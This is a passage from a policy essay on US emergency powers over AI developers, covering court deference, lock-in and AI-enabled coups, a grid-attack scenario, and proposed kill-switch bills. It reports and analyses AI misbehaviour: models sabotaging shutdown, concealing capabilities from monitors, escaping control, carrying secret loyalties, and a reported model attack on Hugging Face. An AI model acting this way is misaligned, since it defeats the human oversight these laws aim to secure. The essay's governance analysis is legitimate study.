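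In cases unrelated to the war, people claiming a violation of their rights were about ten percentage points less likely to win during a war. This is a large effect, since they have won about half their cases since 1953. But in cases that arose from the war itself, such as those about the draft or war protests, whether the war was still going on made no detectable difference.

Epstein and colleagues suggest that in war-related cases, judges stop weighing liberty against security and ask whether Congress authorised what the president did. The *Endo*, tariff and National Guard rulings fit this explanation well. If it is right, an AI developer should put its statutory arguments first.

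The result for war-related cases is weaker than it looks, because the study included only 62 of them and could easily have missed a moderate effect. It also compared cases decided during a war with cases decided after it, so the result would have been the same if judges had deferred to the government equally in both periods.

The effect of a crisis may also fade quickly. Levey (2013) found that the Court became more conservative in civil-liberties and criminal cases after September 11, but only in the terms that began in 2001 and 2002.

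### Should judges defer?

Eric Posner and Adrian Vermeule, who also criticised the ratchet theory, think that judges are right to defer to the executive. They argue in *Terror in the Balance* (2007) that every government has to trade some liberty for security, and that an emergency changes the right balance. The executive has the intelligence reports and the experts and can act within hours, while judges know less, take months, and are used to rules designed for normal times.

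Posner and Vermeule argue that judges cannot reliably tell when the executive is wrong, not that the executive is always right. A judge who wrongly blocks a security measure may also cause deaths.

David Cole, a law professor and civil-liberties lawyer, argues in *Judging the Next Emergency* (2003) that even a ruling that comes after a crisis can restrain the government in the next one. Courts did not stop the government from jailing critics of the First World War, but in *Brandenburg v. Ohio* (1969) the Supreme Court protected even advocacy of violence unless the speaker intends to provoke immediate lawbreaking and is likely to succeed. After September 11 the government did not try to jail people simply for opposing its wars, which Cole attributes partly to such precedents.

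In a later review of *Terror in the Balance*, Cole objected that Posner and Vermeule trust the executive to weigh liberty fairly even though it has strong political reasons not to. Officials get the blame for an attack, and the people they detain are often foreigners who can't vote.

The political theorist Stephen Holmes argued against the idea that rules get in the way in an emergency. Hospital staff follow strict routines in emergencies, such as checking a patient's blood type before a transfusion, because people under pressure make mistakes. Having to justify an order to a judge could catch errors in the same way.

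*Korematsu* is a serious problem for the argument that courts should defer to the government because it has more information. The government did know more than the judges, and its lawyers used that advantage to mislead them. The argument that emergencies require speed is better, but it justifies deference for days or weeks, not years. Neither argument applies to many of the questions courts decide in emergencies. For example, a president's intelligence reports don't help a court decide whether the power to "regulate" includes the power to tax.

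### An AI developer in court

Courts can act quickly when they want to. In the Alien Enemies Act case, lawyers for detainees in Texas asked a district judge for emergency help at 12:34 a.m. on 18 April 2025. Less than 24 hours later, the Supreme Court ordered the government not to deport them, according to the Fifth Circuit's account of the case. The law professor Steve Vladeck notes that the government has not publicly deported anyone under the Act since March 2025, although the Supreme Court never decided whether Trump had used it lawfully.

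An AI developer might find it harder to get an order that quickly. The detainees faced removal to a foreign prison and wanted only to stay where they were, whereas a developer would be asking a judge to let it keep running a model that the government called dangerous. Judges have to weigh the harm on each side, and few would want to risk responsibility for an attack on a hospital.

The government's evidence might also be classified. A judge can read it in private, but the developer's lawyers may not see it and would struggle to answer it. The government can also claim that some evidence is too secret to use in court, which sometimes ends a case. In 2011 the federal appeals court in Washington told judges in the Guantánamo cases to presume that officials had recorded their intelligence reports accurately, and detainees rarely won after that.

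Even with all the evidence, a judge would have trouble checking a claim such as "this model can plan an attack on the power grid". Running the model once would prove little, because the result depends on the instructions, the tools available and how many attempts the testers make. A court can appoint its own expert, but that takes time, and the expert might need a security clearance.

Posner and Vermeule's argument about information is weaker in one respect when applied to AI developers. A developer has the model, records of how people use it and staff who understand it, whereas Hamdi could not investigate his own capture from a military jail. In the San Francisco case, Anthropic used what it knew to rebut the claim that it could shut off a model the Pentagon was already running. The government would still know more than a developer about who was planning to misuse a model.

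Many disputes will never reach a judge, because a frontier developer needs the government's business and permits. Two small businesses brought one of the tariff cases, and five small businesses and twelve states brought the other. An AI developer's customers might also be willing to sue over a shutdown, but a court could hold that they have no right to challenge an order addressed to the developer.

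The government can also end a case by withdrawing the order. The Commerce Department lifted its June restriction on Anthropic's models after 19 days, long before a court could have ruled on its legality. Courts sometimes decide a dispute that has ended if it is likely to recur and such disputes always end before a court can rule. A developer could ask for this, but the deportation case shows that judges may not agree. Vladeck points out that the government can also lose in several lower courts and choose not to appeal, which avoids a ruling that would bind it everywhere.

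### What a late ruling can undo

Money is the easiest thing to return, but repayment still takes time. *Despite Trump administration's efforts to limit tariff refunds* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports that importers were due about $166 billion after the tariff ruling and that the government had repaid more than $115 billion by August. Thousands of small importers were still waiting in November. The administration wanted to pay only importers that had sued. Shoppers who had paid higher prices depended on companies to pass the refunds on.

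A court can also lift a ban on an AI model or cancel a designation such as the one against Anthropic, but it can't restore the customers the developer lost in the meantime. Frontier models go out of date within months, so a model banned for as long as the tariffs lasted could have no commercial value left when the ban ended.

Courts effectively cannot reverse some emergency actions once they are taken. On 15 March 2025, the US government flew more than a hundred Venezuelans to a prison in El Salvador under the Alien Enemies Act. A judge ordered the planes back while they were in the air, but they did not turn around, and the men spent about four months in the prison.

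A similar problem would arise if a government unlawfully copied a developer's model weights. A judge could order the government to delete them, but could not be sure whether a secret agency had kept a copy, and could not make the government's engineers forget what they had learned from the weights.

A judge could also cause permanent harm by wrongly blocking a government order that bars a developer from publishing a dangerous model. If the developer released the weights before the appeal was decided, a government win could not undo the release.

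## Would an AI crisis concentrate control for good?

Most working democracies have given their emergency powers back, and the US government returned nearly every business it took over in the world wars. An AI crisis might end differently if it led to lock-in, where nobody can realistically take control back once a few people have it.

The argument that it would has five steps:

1. A serious AI crisis persuades people that the government must take control of the most capable systems.
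2. The government can do this quickly, because only a few companies make or run those systems.
3. The threat never clearly ends, so the government keeps its emergency powers.
4. AI takes over the work of officials and soldiers, who used to limit rulers by refusing to obey.
5. Whoever controls the best systems uses them to stay in control.

Each step makes the next more likely but doesn't guarantee it. If each had a 70 per cent chance of following from the ones before, all five would happen about 17 per cent of the time. These numbers are only illustrative, but they show how lock-in could be unlikely and still worth worrying about.

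### A few companies and many levers

After a serious attack or accident, officials would want more say over AI, and much of the public would probably agree. *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?*, a June 2026 essay in the Cairo Review, suggests that American control may grow more through improvised responses to crises than through legislation. It argues that pressure for more authority usually builds when a dispute reveals that nobody has clear authority over releasing a model. The June order to Anthropic fits this pattern only partly, since the government lifted it within three weeks.

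A government could gain more control over AI without bringing its development into a single government project. *Soft Nationalization*, a 2024 essay, considers such a project unlikely in an industry with more than $1 trillion of private funding and tens of thousands of participants. It predicts that the government will gain influence gradually, by adding one policy after another. This would be harder to notice than a takeover, but it should also be easier to reverse, because a later government could drop an export rule and keep a reporting duty or a contract.

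Within the United States, the government would need to control only a few companies. jhallard, who used to work at a frontier laboratory, counts three or four that can produce the best models. Frontier laboratories also depend heavily on a handful of cloud companies. The Cairo Review cites reports that, before the June order, Amazon's cloud division alerted officials to a possible way around Fable 5's safeguards. With the cloud companies' help, a president could cut off much of a laboratory's computing power without sending the laboratory an order. This control would not extend to developers in China.

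### An emergency without an end

Rozenshtein (2025), in *The Unitary Artificial Executive*, gives the fullest argument that an AI emergency would be permanent. In this account, courts and Congress have seldom restrained presidents in an emergency, and the main limit on their power was that emergencies were rare and eventually ended. AI removes that limit because it helps attackers more than defenders, so there will always be an enemy capable of a damaging attack. The president's own AI systems might soon decide what counts as a threat.

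History is weak evidence that an AI crisis would concentrate control for good. About fifty national emergencies are in force in the United States, so in law they have long been common and long-lasting. Most haven't given a president any power that a successor couldn't give up. A permanent AI emergency therefore wouldn't lock in control by itself. Whether it did would depend on what the government built and ran during the emergency.

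Whether AI favours attackers is an empirical question. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, reports in *Open-weight models* that a downloadable model called GLM 5.3 turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the fixes. This supports Rozenshtein's argument, because nobody can recall a model once people have downloaded it. But software makers could deliver fixes sooner, and they can use the same models to find weaknesses before attackers do.

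### Who could still refuse?

A ruler who wants to stay in power illegally needs many people to cooperate. In Seoul in 2024, half-hearted soldiers and police gave the National Assembly time to vote against martial law.

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that AI could remove this protection. A leader could replace officials and soldiers with AI systems loyal to that leader alone. Someone could also build a secret loyalty into systems that appear to obey the law, and those systems might pass it on to the models they help train. Or a small group might have access to much better AI than anyone else has and use it to plan a takeover. The plotters could be heads of state, military officers or the leaders of AI companies.

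Emergency powers could make each of these easier. A government that can force a developer to retrain a model can remove the model's refusals. If it can do this in secret, outsiders have little chance of finding a hidden loyalty in the model. If it takes the best models for itself, it has the exclusive access that a plot would need.

Armed forces still depend on soldiers for physical force, so the use of AI in government offices is a more immediate problem. Rozenshtein points out that presidents have always struggled to control the civil service, partly because officials can delay or misread instructions. In 2025 the Trump administration used Llama 2, a downloadable model from Meta, to sort federal employees' replies to an email pressing them to accept new conditions or resign. A government could use similar software to check every memo against the president's known views. Meta couldn't have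 stopped the administration from using Llama, because anyone can download and run it. Downloadable models make it harder for a government to control other people's use of AI, but they also let the government use AI over a developer's objections.

AI might also preserve the old protection. Davidson and colleagues want developers to train models to refuse to help with a coup, as a conscientious officer would. Whether this works depends partly on whether a government could have that training removed in an emergency. Hegseth's February ultimatum can be read as a demand to retrain Claude without its restrictions, which would have raised the same issue.

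### How fast control leaks

A government could use the best AI to stay in power only if that AI kept its lead. The lead over models that anyone can download is currently a few months. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compares these models with the best closed models available to the public. On 3 December, the leading downloadable model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, matched a score that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best American downloadable model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Epoch AI uses a different index and puts the average lag since January at four months.

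If a government had taken sole control of Fable 5.1 at the start of September, anyone with enough computing power would have had something about as good by early November. This is the best evidence against lock-in, but there are three problems with relying on it.

Raschka can measure only publicly available models, and notes that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier in private. A government that kept its models secret could have a longer lead than anyone outside knew.

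Companies also choose whether to publish their models' weights. The US government could try to stop Amazon from publishing, and the Chinese government could tell Moonshot to stop. Americans who hope that downloadable models will limit their own government are partly relying on the Chinese government to let companies like Moonshot publish them.

Finally, weights are of little use without computing power. *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* (Krywko, 2026) reports that Moonshot stopped accepting new subscriptions three days after unveiling Kimi K3 because demand had overwhelmed its capacity. A government that controlled most data centres could run far more copies of a published model than its opponents.

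*An AI Manhattan Project is Not Inevitable*, a reply to supporters of a national AI project, asks which hard step in building advanced AI a government could keep its rivals from reproducing. The software that helps a model carry out longer tasks isn't a good candidate, because a few engineers at the author's startup built an effective version in a few months. Chips and very large data centres seem to be better candidates, so a government that wanted lasting control would probably have to control computing power as well as models.

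Leakage makes lasting control difficult, but if dangerous models keep spreading, the government will always have a reason to extend the emergency, even though its orders to American companies do little about the danger. The emergency could then continue indefinitely without giving the government much control over AI. This would be bad for the companies and for civil liberties, but it wouldn't be lock-in.

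### Would the researchers stay?

A government that took over a laboratory might also find that the best work had moved elsewhere. jhallard imagines a developer that loses a long fight over retraining its model. Staff stop working late and start documenting everything to protect themselves, so the new version takes twice as long as usual. Three or four senior researchers leave within a month. Investors become nervous, and the company struggles to pay for the computing power it has promised to buy. The government guarantees those commitments in exchange for board seats and more classified work. Security clearances then divide the staff, development slows, and customers leave, so the government ends up in control of a company that has fallen behind.

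The story is invented, but Meta's experience makes its central point plausible. Meta hired top researchers from its rivals with pay packages worth tens of millions of dollars and still hadn't caught up with the leaders when jhallard was writing.

Whether researchers stayed after a takeover would probably depend a good deal on the reason for it. In jhallard's scenario, the researchers most likely to leave are those who object to what the government wants from the model. After a deadly attack, many of the same researchers might want to help, as physicists did in the Manhattan Project.

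jhallard also expects the researchers to lose their leverage, because every frontier laboratory is trying to automate its own research. A laboratory that depends on 200 irreplaceable people breaks when a government squeezes it. If the same laboratory came to depend on 15 executives and largely automated research, the government could replace the executives. A patient government could just wait for this to happen. Staff are therefore a real obstacle to lock-in now, but a crisis several years from now might meet much less resistance.

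### The case for a government project

Some people think that leaving advanced AI with private companies is too dangerous, even if government control has its own risks. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known version of this argument in *Situational Awareness* (2024). Its section "IV. The Project" predicts that by 2027 or 2028 the US government will be running some form of national project to build superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than people. The government wouldn't have to own the laboratories, which might merge more or less voluntarily and work for it much as Boeing and Lockheed Martin do, with Congress providing money and oversight.

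Aschenbrenner thinks security alone justifies the project. He expects China's intelligence services to make stealing the weights a top priority, and thinks a private company probably couldn't keep them out without government help. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), a report by the consultancy Gladstone AI, calls the frontier laboratories "almost certainly CCP-penetrated", meaning the Chinese Communist Party already has access. War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* (2025) cites Gladstone's findings and argues that a Chinese lead, perhaps won through theft, is at least as serious a danger as losing control of AI.

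Safety is another reason for a single project. Competing laboratories have trouble agreeing to slow down, but a single project with a clear lead could delay a training run for three months if its safety results were ambiguous. Aschenbrenner is confident that the government would handle such decisions better than startups, but not that it would handle them well.

Aschenbrenner also worries that the chief executive of a company with superintelligence could overthrow the government. He argues that constitutions, courts and military norms have restrained governments for centuries, while the governance arrangements at AI labs "collapsed the first time they were tested". The army could already seize power if it wanted to, he adds, and nobody proposes giving private companies nuclear weapons to prevent this.

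The security argument is strong, but it mainly supports having the government guard data centres and vet staff. The government could do both without deciding what the models do or who may use them. Governments also sometimes fail to keep secrets, as the Soviet spies in the Manhattan Project and Edward Snowden showed.

The worry about chief executives is a better argument for government control. But Aschenbrenner relies partly on generals refusing illegal orders to restrain the government. If AI replaces those generals or the people under them, this restraint survives only if the models also refuse such orders. Aschenbrenner and the writers who fear AI-enabled coups therefore disagree less about the danger than about whether the old checks on governments would still work.

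Aschenbrenner expects companies to pursue civilian uses once the danger has passed, as Boeing used what it had learned from building bombers to make the 707 airliner. The government would keep military uses for itself, so part of its control would be permanent even in this hopeful scenario.

### Are private owners the greater danger?

Ackerman (2026), in *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations*, argues that control over AI is already too concentrated, in the hands of rich people whom nobody can vote out. Ackerman adds that AI companies are embedding themselves in the security state, and wants the government to seize and nationalise them without rescuing their owners.

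On this view, emergency law is the public's remedy. *The Best Safeguard Against Artificial Intelligence Is the Constitution*, published in The New Republic in 2023, proposed a fairly mild version. The president would put nonvoting, government-paid directors on the boards of AI companies. They could read every internal document about AI development and would report to Congress. The president's order would expire after a year unless the government renewed it because of security concerns the directors had identified.

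This would leave the companies in private hands and give Congress information it now lacks. But the article also suggests that if the Supreme Court ruled against the plan, a president facing a true emergency could ignore the ruling, as Abraham Lincoln defied a chief justice in 1861. A president who could do that would be far more dangerous than the companies the plan is meant to restrain.

Private control has some advantages for people who fear lock-in. Companies compete, customers can leave, and no AI company has an army. The R Street Institute warns that government ownership would let officials decide which firms deserve support and which uses of AI are acceptable. But customers can't do much about a company that uses its best model only internally, and Davidson and colleagues take the danger from company leaders as seriously as the danger from presidents.

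Ackerman is right that a private monopoly could be just as hard to undo as a public one. But seizing the companies could finish absorbing them into the security state, unless the new owner were somehow independent of the president and the Pentagon. If several laboratories had separate owners and the government could inspect or stop any of them, more people would be in a position to refuse than under a private monopoly or a merged national project.

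### An attack on the power grid

Rozenshtein imagines a foreign power using AI to attack American infrastructure such as the power grid. Within hours, the president invokes IEEPA, the Defense Production Act and constitutional powers, and AI starts monitoring network traffic and screening financial transactions. The surveillance continues even though the crisis might pass in 48 hours. The legal deadlines show which parts of this scenario are most likely. Suppose the attack blacks out several eastern states while the Defense Production Act is in force.

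In the first hour, no vote or report would be due, and the president might not need to declare a new national emergency. The government could freeze foreign attackers' assets under the 2015 cyber emergency and order utilities to isolate suspect foreign equipment under the grid emergency of August 2026. The president could also declare a "grid security emergency" under a 2015 amendment to the Federal Power Act, which lets the energy secretary give utilities orders for fifteen days at a time. If an American company ran the AI model behind the attack, the Commerce Department could restrict foreign access to it. Officials would surely call the developers and cloud companies too.

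By day 2, power is back in most places. Some companies that received emergency orders under the Defense Production Act had only six hours to respond, so a frontier developer may already be putting the government's network defenders ahead of its other customers. If American forces have struck back, the War Powers Resolution of 1973 requires a report to Congress within 48 hours, though a president might argue that a purely digital counterattack doesn't count. In another of Rozenshtein's scenarios, an automated system completes such a counterattack in three minutes, before the president learns of it.

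Surveillance has the weakest legal basis of these measures. Neither IEEPA nor the Defense Production Act clearly lets the government monitor Americans' ordinary internet traffic. The attorney general can approve an emergency wiretap on a suspected foreign agent, but must apply to a court within seven days. Internet companies might help voluntarily, in which case there may be no order to challenge.

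By month 6, the grid orders would have needed about eleven renewals to stay in force continuously, each with a written finding by the president that the grid emergency still existed. If the president did declare a new national emergency, Congress is now supposed to consider ending it, but could let the date pass without doing so. Downloadable models have probably caught up with the one the attackers used. Utilities have installed a defence system that runs on a frontier model, which the government operates under ordinary contracts that don't end when the emergency does.

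By year 2, the president has renewed the emergency each year with a short notice. Voters have elected a new House of Representatives, and a court may have ruled on some of the orders. The model from the first week is obsolete, but the defence system, its staff and its data links to the utilities are still in place.

Either house of Congress can still refuse money to a programme that needs new funding every year, and the president can't veto a refusal. But members who voted against funding this one would be voting to switch off the grid's defences.

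In this scenario, the emergency orders are easier to end than the ordinary service that developed under them. That service still wouldn't amount to lock-in, because a later government could hand it to the utilities or to another contractor. It would be much closer to lock-in if the same system also read the messages of legislators and journalists.

### War, an escaped model and a crash

War is the most dangerous trigger in the long run because it would give the president the broadest powers and speed up the replacement of soldiers with AI. It is less dangerous in one respect, since everyone can usually see when a war is over. But military dependence on frontier models could easily outlast the fighting, and the Cairo Review lists that dependence among the things most likely to bring harder government control.

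The case for quick central action would be strongest if a model escaped its developer's control, but American emergency laws mostly deal with foreign threats and shortages and would be poorly suited to an escape. The government would probably improvise. It would most need the power to stop the model and search for copies, which leaves it with less lasting control than the power to own or operate a model. But it would be hard to know when to end the emergency, since nobody could easily prove that the last copy was gone.

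A sudden economic crisis could produce lasting control with little use of emergency powers. *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* (2026) argues that frontier models cost a great deal and lose value within months, which leaves little time to profit from them. It proposes turning the companies into national laboratories under democratic control if they fail. In jhallard's scenario, the government gains similar control by rescuing a company, guaranteeing its commitments and taking board seats. An owner who agrees to a rescue has nothing to challenge in court, and the government's shares, unlike some emergency powers, don't expire after a year.

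The 2008 financial crisis gives mixed evidence about how such rescues end. The US government took large stakes in the insurer AIG and the carmaker General Motors and had sold them by the end of 2013. It also took control of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, which support much of the American mortgage market, and still controlled them more than sixteen years later. The government could leave AIG and General Motors once private investors were willing to take over and little depended on its staying. A rescued AI company that ran hospitals' software or the power grid's defences would be more like Fannie Mae than General Motors, because more would depend on the government staying.

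### What would settle the disagreement?

Much of the argument depends on facts that nobody knows yet, such as how long a lead in AI lasts. If downloadable models stay within a few months of the best closed ones, a government will struggle to keep exclusive control. If the gap grows to more than a year, or if laboratories have far stronger models than they release, lock-in becomes much more plausible. Raschka's comparison can track the gap between released models, but only people with access to secret models could check whether laboratories are holding back stronger ones.

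People who expect a permanent emergency also assume that AI will keep favouring attackers. Records of attacks on utilities and hospitals could test that assumption. If the damage falls as defenders adopt AI, the threat may fade enough for a government to end the emergency. If the damage keeps rising despite good defences, both Rozenshtein's prediction and the case for some central control look stronger.

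The most useful evidence on the security of private laboratories would be a comparison with a government facility, which Aschenbrenner's supporters haven't yet provided. Testers could try to steal a dummy model from several private laboratories and from a government facility. If they failed only at the government facility, that would be a good reason to move the most dangerous work there. If they succeeded everywhere, moving the work would concentrate control without protecting the weights.

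The role of staff is harder to test before a takeover. It would help to know how much a laboratory slows down when senior researchers leave, and whether that effect shrinks as AI does more of the research. If departures no longer slow research much, governments will be able to control laboratories without losing what makes them valuable.

The most important disagreement is probably over whether officials, soldiers or AI models would refuse an illegal order. Independent testers could give military and government models such orders in realistic exercises, and check whether anyone could secretly retrain them to comply. If the models obeyed or could be secretly retrained to, the government would already have lost one of the checks that Aschenbrenner relies on. Passing these tests wouldn't prove that a model would refuse in a real crisis.

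## How could emergency powers over AI be written so that they end?

American law has no emergency power designed to stop a dangerous AI model, so in a crisis officials would have to adapt a law meant for something else. Supporters of writing such a power in advance expect a calm legislature to make it narrower than one a frightened president would improvise. Their best example is the June order to Anthropic. The sponsors of one bill complain in the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026) that the Commerce Department "had to awkwardly use an export law".

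Opponents reply that an official who would hesitate to stretch an export law to order a shutdown might be willing to use a power that Congress had created for that purpose. The developer would also find an expressly authorised shutdown much harder to challenge.

The supporters have the better argument, but only if the narrow power replaces the broad ones. South Africa's strict emergency clause had little effect during the pandemic because ministers could use another law that was easier to invoke. A careful AI statute would have just as little effect if the president could ignore it and send the developer another export letter.

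### The AI Kill Switch Act

On 23 July 2026, days after OpenAI confirmed that its models had attacked Hugging Face, Democrat Ted Lieu and Republican Nathaniel Moran introduced a bill in response, according to Nextgov's *Lawmakers introduce bill mandating kill switches for AI models*.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would apply to AI systems that took more than $100 million in computing power to develop, if the company earns at least $500 million a year from them. The company would have to be able to cut off users and shut the system down. The homeland security secretary would update the definitions of covered companies and systems every year, and so could extend the power to more of them without asking Congress.

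The secretary could use the emergency power after a "covered incident", which means any of these events outside structured testing:

- sabotage of a lawful instruction to shut the system down, or interference with one
- unintended conduct by the system that kills at least ten people or does at least $100 million of economic damage
- the system's concealment of a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism
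- a "loss-of-control scenario", in which the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend

This definition is too narrow in some ways and too broad in others. The secretary must determine that an incident "has occurred", so a credible warning of an attack isn't enough. Lieu's office presents the bill as a response to the problem with Anthropic's models in June, but a model's skill at hacking is not a covered incident. OpenAI could argue that the July attack began in structured testing. But if a coding assistant hid a failed task from its monitoring software, that might count as an incident even if it harmed no one.

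The secretary would act through the director of the government's cybersecurity agency and consult the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence, but would not need their agreement. The order must be proportionate to the incident. It could suspend particular accounts or shut down the whole system.

A company would have 48 hours to ask the secretary to reconsider an order, and would have to obey in the meantime. The secretary would then have five days to answer. Silence would count as a refusal, so a company could be turned down without anyone having read its request. The company could also go to the federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days of the order, but the bill gives the court no deadline. Disobeying an order could cost up to $20 million a day.

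The bill sets no expiry date for these orders and doesn't require Congress to vote on whether to continue them. It also doesn't require the secretary to lift an order when the danger has passed. A company could argue that an old order was no longer proportionate, but by then it would probably have missed the 60-day deadline for going to court.

### The FRONTIER Act

On the same day, Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced a bill with a much more detailed emergency power. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a model. Unlike the Kill Switch Act, it would clearly cover unreleased models.

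The secretary would have to find an "imminent catastrophic risk". This means a present or impending risk that the model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model helping with a weapon, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping human control.

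The secretary could start with a provisional order, which needs only a preliminary determination and lasts up to 45 days. A final order needs a written finding and lasts 90 days. The secretary could renew it any number of times, but each renewal would need a new finding based on the facts at that time.

Every order would have to state the conditions for ending it. The secretary would have to lift the order once those conditions were met, or once lifting it would no longer create an imminent catastrophic risk. If the developer asked for the order to be lifted, the secretary would have 14 days to decide.

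The bill is weakest at the provisional stage. Until a final order followed, courts could hear only constitutional challenges to a provisional one. The secretary wouldn't have to publish the provisional order, although committees of Congress would get a copy within three days. An order that lasted only as long as the June restriction on Anthropic could therefore end without being published or challenged in an ordinary court case.

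### The December bills

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three bills that were before Congress on 4 December. All three would let the government block dangerous models. One of them, Trahan's revision of FRONTIER, contains no binding federal safety standards and, unlike the July version, would not override stronger state laws. Obernolte has not formally joined the revision.

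Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, which Targeted News Service dates to 3 December, would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. If officials did nothing, a developer would have to wait, whereas under FRONTIER it could go ahead. An expiry date on emergency orders would therefore protect a developer less under MONITOR, because the government could keep a new model off the market by not approving it.

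The SAFE AI Act is a discussion draft from two Democrats, Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer, and a Republican, Celeste Maloy. Jacobs promises "targeted emergency authority" over models that pose "a serious and immediate danger" (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). The draft would also put government evaluators inside AI companies and let the commerce secretary block a model's release.

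Hashim and colleagues think SAFE is the strongest of the three but worry that most of it wouldn't take effect for 18 months. The emergency power would start almost immediately. Until the rest took effect, the secretary could halt a model but would lack the ordinary rules and, probably, the evaluators whose evidence would show when to halt one. Officials might well use emergency orders for problems that aren't emergencies.

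None of these bills is law, and any that Congress hasn't passed by 3 January 2027 will have to start again.

### The EU's standing power

Article 93 of the EU's AI Act gives the European Commission a standing power to request the recall of a general-purpose model where this is "necessary and appropriate". The recall is called a request, but the Commission can fine a developer that refuses up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can first discuss the problem with the developer and make the developer's promises binding instead. It must give the developer at least ten working days to respond unless the matter is too urgent.

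Article 93 sets no expiry date for a recall. A developer can ask the EU's courts to annul the decision, and the courts can suspend it while they consider the case. The lack of an expiry date is reasonable for a defective product, which should stay off the market until somebody fixes it, but less suitable for an order issued in a hurry on incomplete evidence.

### What should trigger the power, and who should agree?

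A trigger that judges can test is the best protection against a false emergency, as the Canadian rulings on the 2022 declaration showed. But deaths and damage are easy to count only after they happen, and a law meant to prevent a disaster has to rely on a forecast. Numerical thresholds can also exclude real dangers. If a model helped criminals attack a hundred hospitals separately, causing $20 million in damage each time, the attacks might not meet FRONTIER's test, because no single incident would reach $1 billion.

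Anthropic has circulated a draft bill with the same numbers. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the government could block a model only over a foreseeable, imminent risk of harm on that scale from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading control. In *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, Hashim (2026) objects that this arguably makes it legally harder to stop a dangerous model than it is now. The criticism is fair for a narrow trigger that applies from the first hour. A better rule might accept a credible warning for the first few days and require firmer evidence after that.

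Requiring a second person's agreement makes it harder to use the power on a pretext, as long as that person can safely refuse. Under the Kill Switch Act, the officials the secretary must consult all serve the same president. Under FRONTIER, the secretary would consult an under secretary they had appointed and could overrule.

Technical staff may not be independent either. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reports that staff at the Commerce Department's centre for AI safety, nominally an independent division, were recently asked to report informally to a White House office. A judge would be a safer choice, because the president can't dismiss one. The judge could review the order a few days after it took effect, as with emergency wiretaps, which would answer the usual objection that review causes delay.

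### How far should an order go, and for how long?

The government could often block a model's cybersecurity functions, or limit who can use them, without shutting the model down. A duty to choose the least restrictive measure would protect hospitals and businesses that rely on the model. In the first hours, though, nobody may know which functions are dangerous, and a partial block may be easy to get around.

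FRONTIER deals with this fairly well. The secretary could begin with a broad order but would have to lift any part that was no longer needed. However, unless the order said otherwise, it would also cover later models trained largely on the suspended model's outputs, so it could delay a company's next product. The Kill Switch Act sensibly requires the secretary to consider whether companies must be able to move users to a backup system or an earlier version of the model.

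A short time limit on an emergency order means that whoever wants to extend it has to justify doing so. But the order can also expire before the danger has passed. Allowing renewals solves that problem, but if they are too easy to get, the time limit no longer ensures that the order ends. Under FRONTIER, the same official could issue a provisional order, a final order and three renewals, keeping a model offline for 405 days, by which time it would probably be obsolete.

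Congress could let the secretary renew an order once, then require a congressional vote for each further renewal, perhaps with a larger majority each time. A deadlocked Congress might then let a necessary order lapse. That risk seems acceptable after four or five months, when the government has had time to prepare its case and Congress to write a permanent rule.

### Publication and review

An unpublished order is hard to end because legislators don't know it exists and customers can't complain about it. Conner notes that the administration's testing framework is still unpublished. Even if an order's technical details have to stay secret, officials can make its existence, legal basis and expiry date public. FRONTIER takes roughly this approach to final orders and would make the secretary justify anything left out.

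The Kill Switch Act would not require orders to be published, but the company would have to tell the system's users about an order where practicable. A complete shutdown of a system with millions of users could hardly stay secret, though an order to suspend a few accounts could.

Fast review matters because models go out of date quickly, but a hurried judge might lift a necessary order by mistake. A statute could reduce this risk by requiring a hearing within a week or two while leaving the order in force until the judge decides.

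FRONTIER instead offers a hearing inside the Commerce Department, with a decision within 30 days of the request. The developer would get all the information the secretary had relied on, and the secretary would have to show that adequate evidence supported the order. Those rights are valuable, but the secretary who issued the order could also choose the hearing officer.

### Paying for mistakes and returning copies

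If the government had to compensate developers for shutdowns, it would have a reason to keep them short, but also a reason to avoid necessary ones, since a frontier model can earn billions of dollars a year. The public would understandably object to paying a company whose carelessness had caused the emergency. One compromise is to pay only when the developer was not at fault or a court found the order unlawful. Neither July bill offers compensation.

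Neither bill lets the government seize a company, so neither has rules for returning one. A law that did allow seizure would need to set a return date and specify who pays for equipment that has worn out or become obsolete.

Copies of weights are a more immediate problem. The Kill Switch Act would require a company to preserve a suspended model's weights, which makes sense because investigators need evidence and the company may later get permission to restart the model. But the government could check compliance through on-site inspections and "other forensic review", and the bill has no rule about copies that inspectors make.

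A duty to delete those copies would help, though it would be hard to enforce. The government might also have a good reason to keep one, such as studying a stolen model that criminals were still using. Requiring inspectors to work on the company's own machines where possible would be safer. If a copy had to leave the company, the law could specify who held it, require a record of everyone who used it, and set a date for its destruction.

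### Keeping the power to its purpose

A government could use a safety order to punish a critic or win a contract dispute. The Kill Switch Act, for example, would let the secretary order a company, after an incident, to suspend users the secretary had identified as likely to break the law or the system's terms of service. The order would have to be proportionate to the incident, but the Act doesn't expressly forbid using it against journalists or political opponents.

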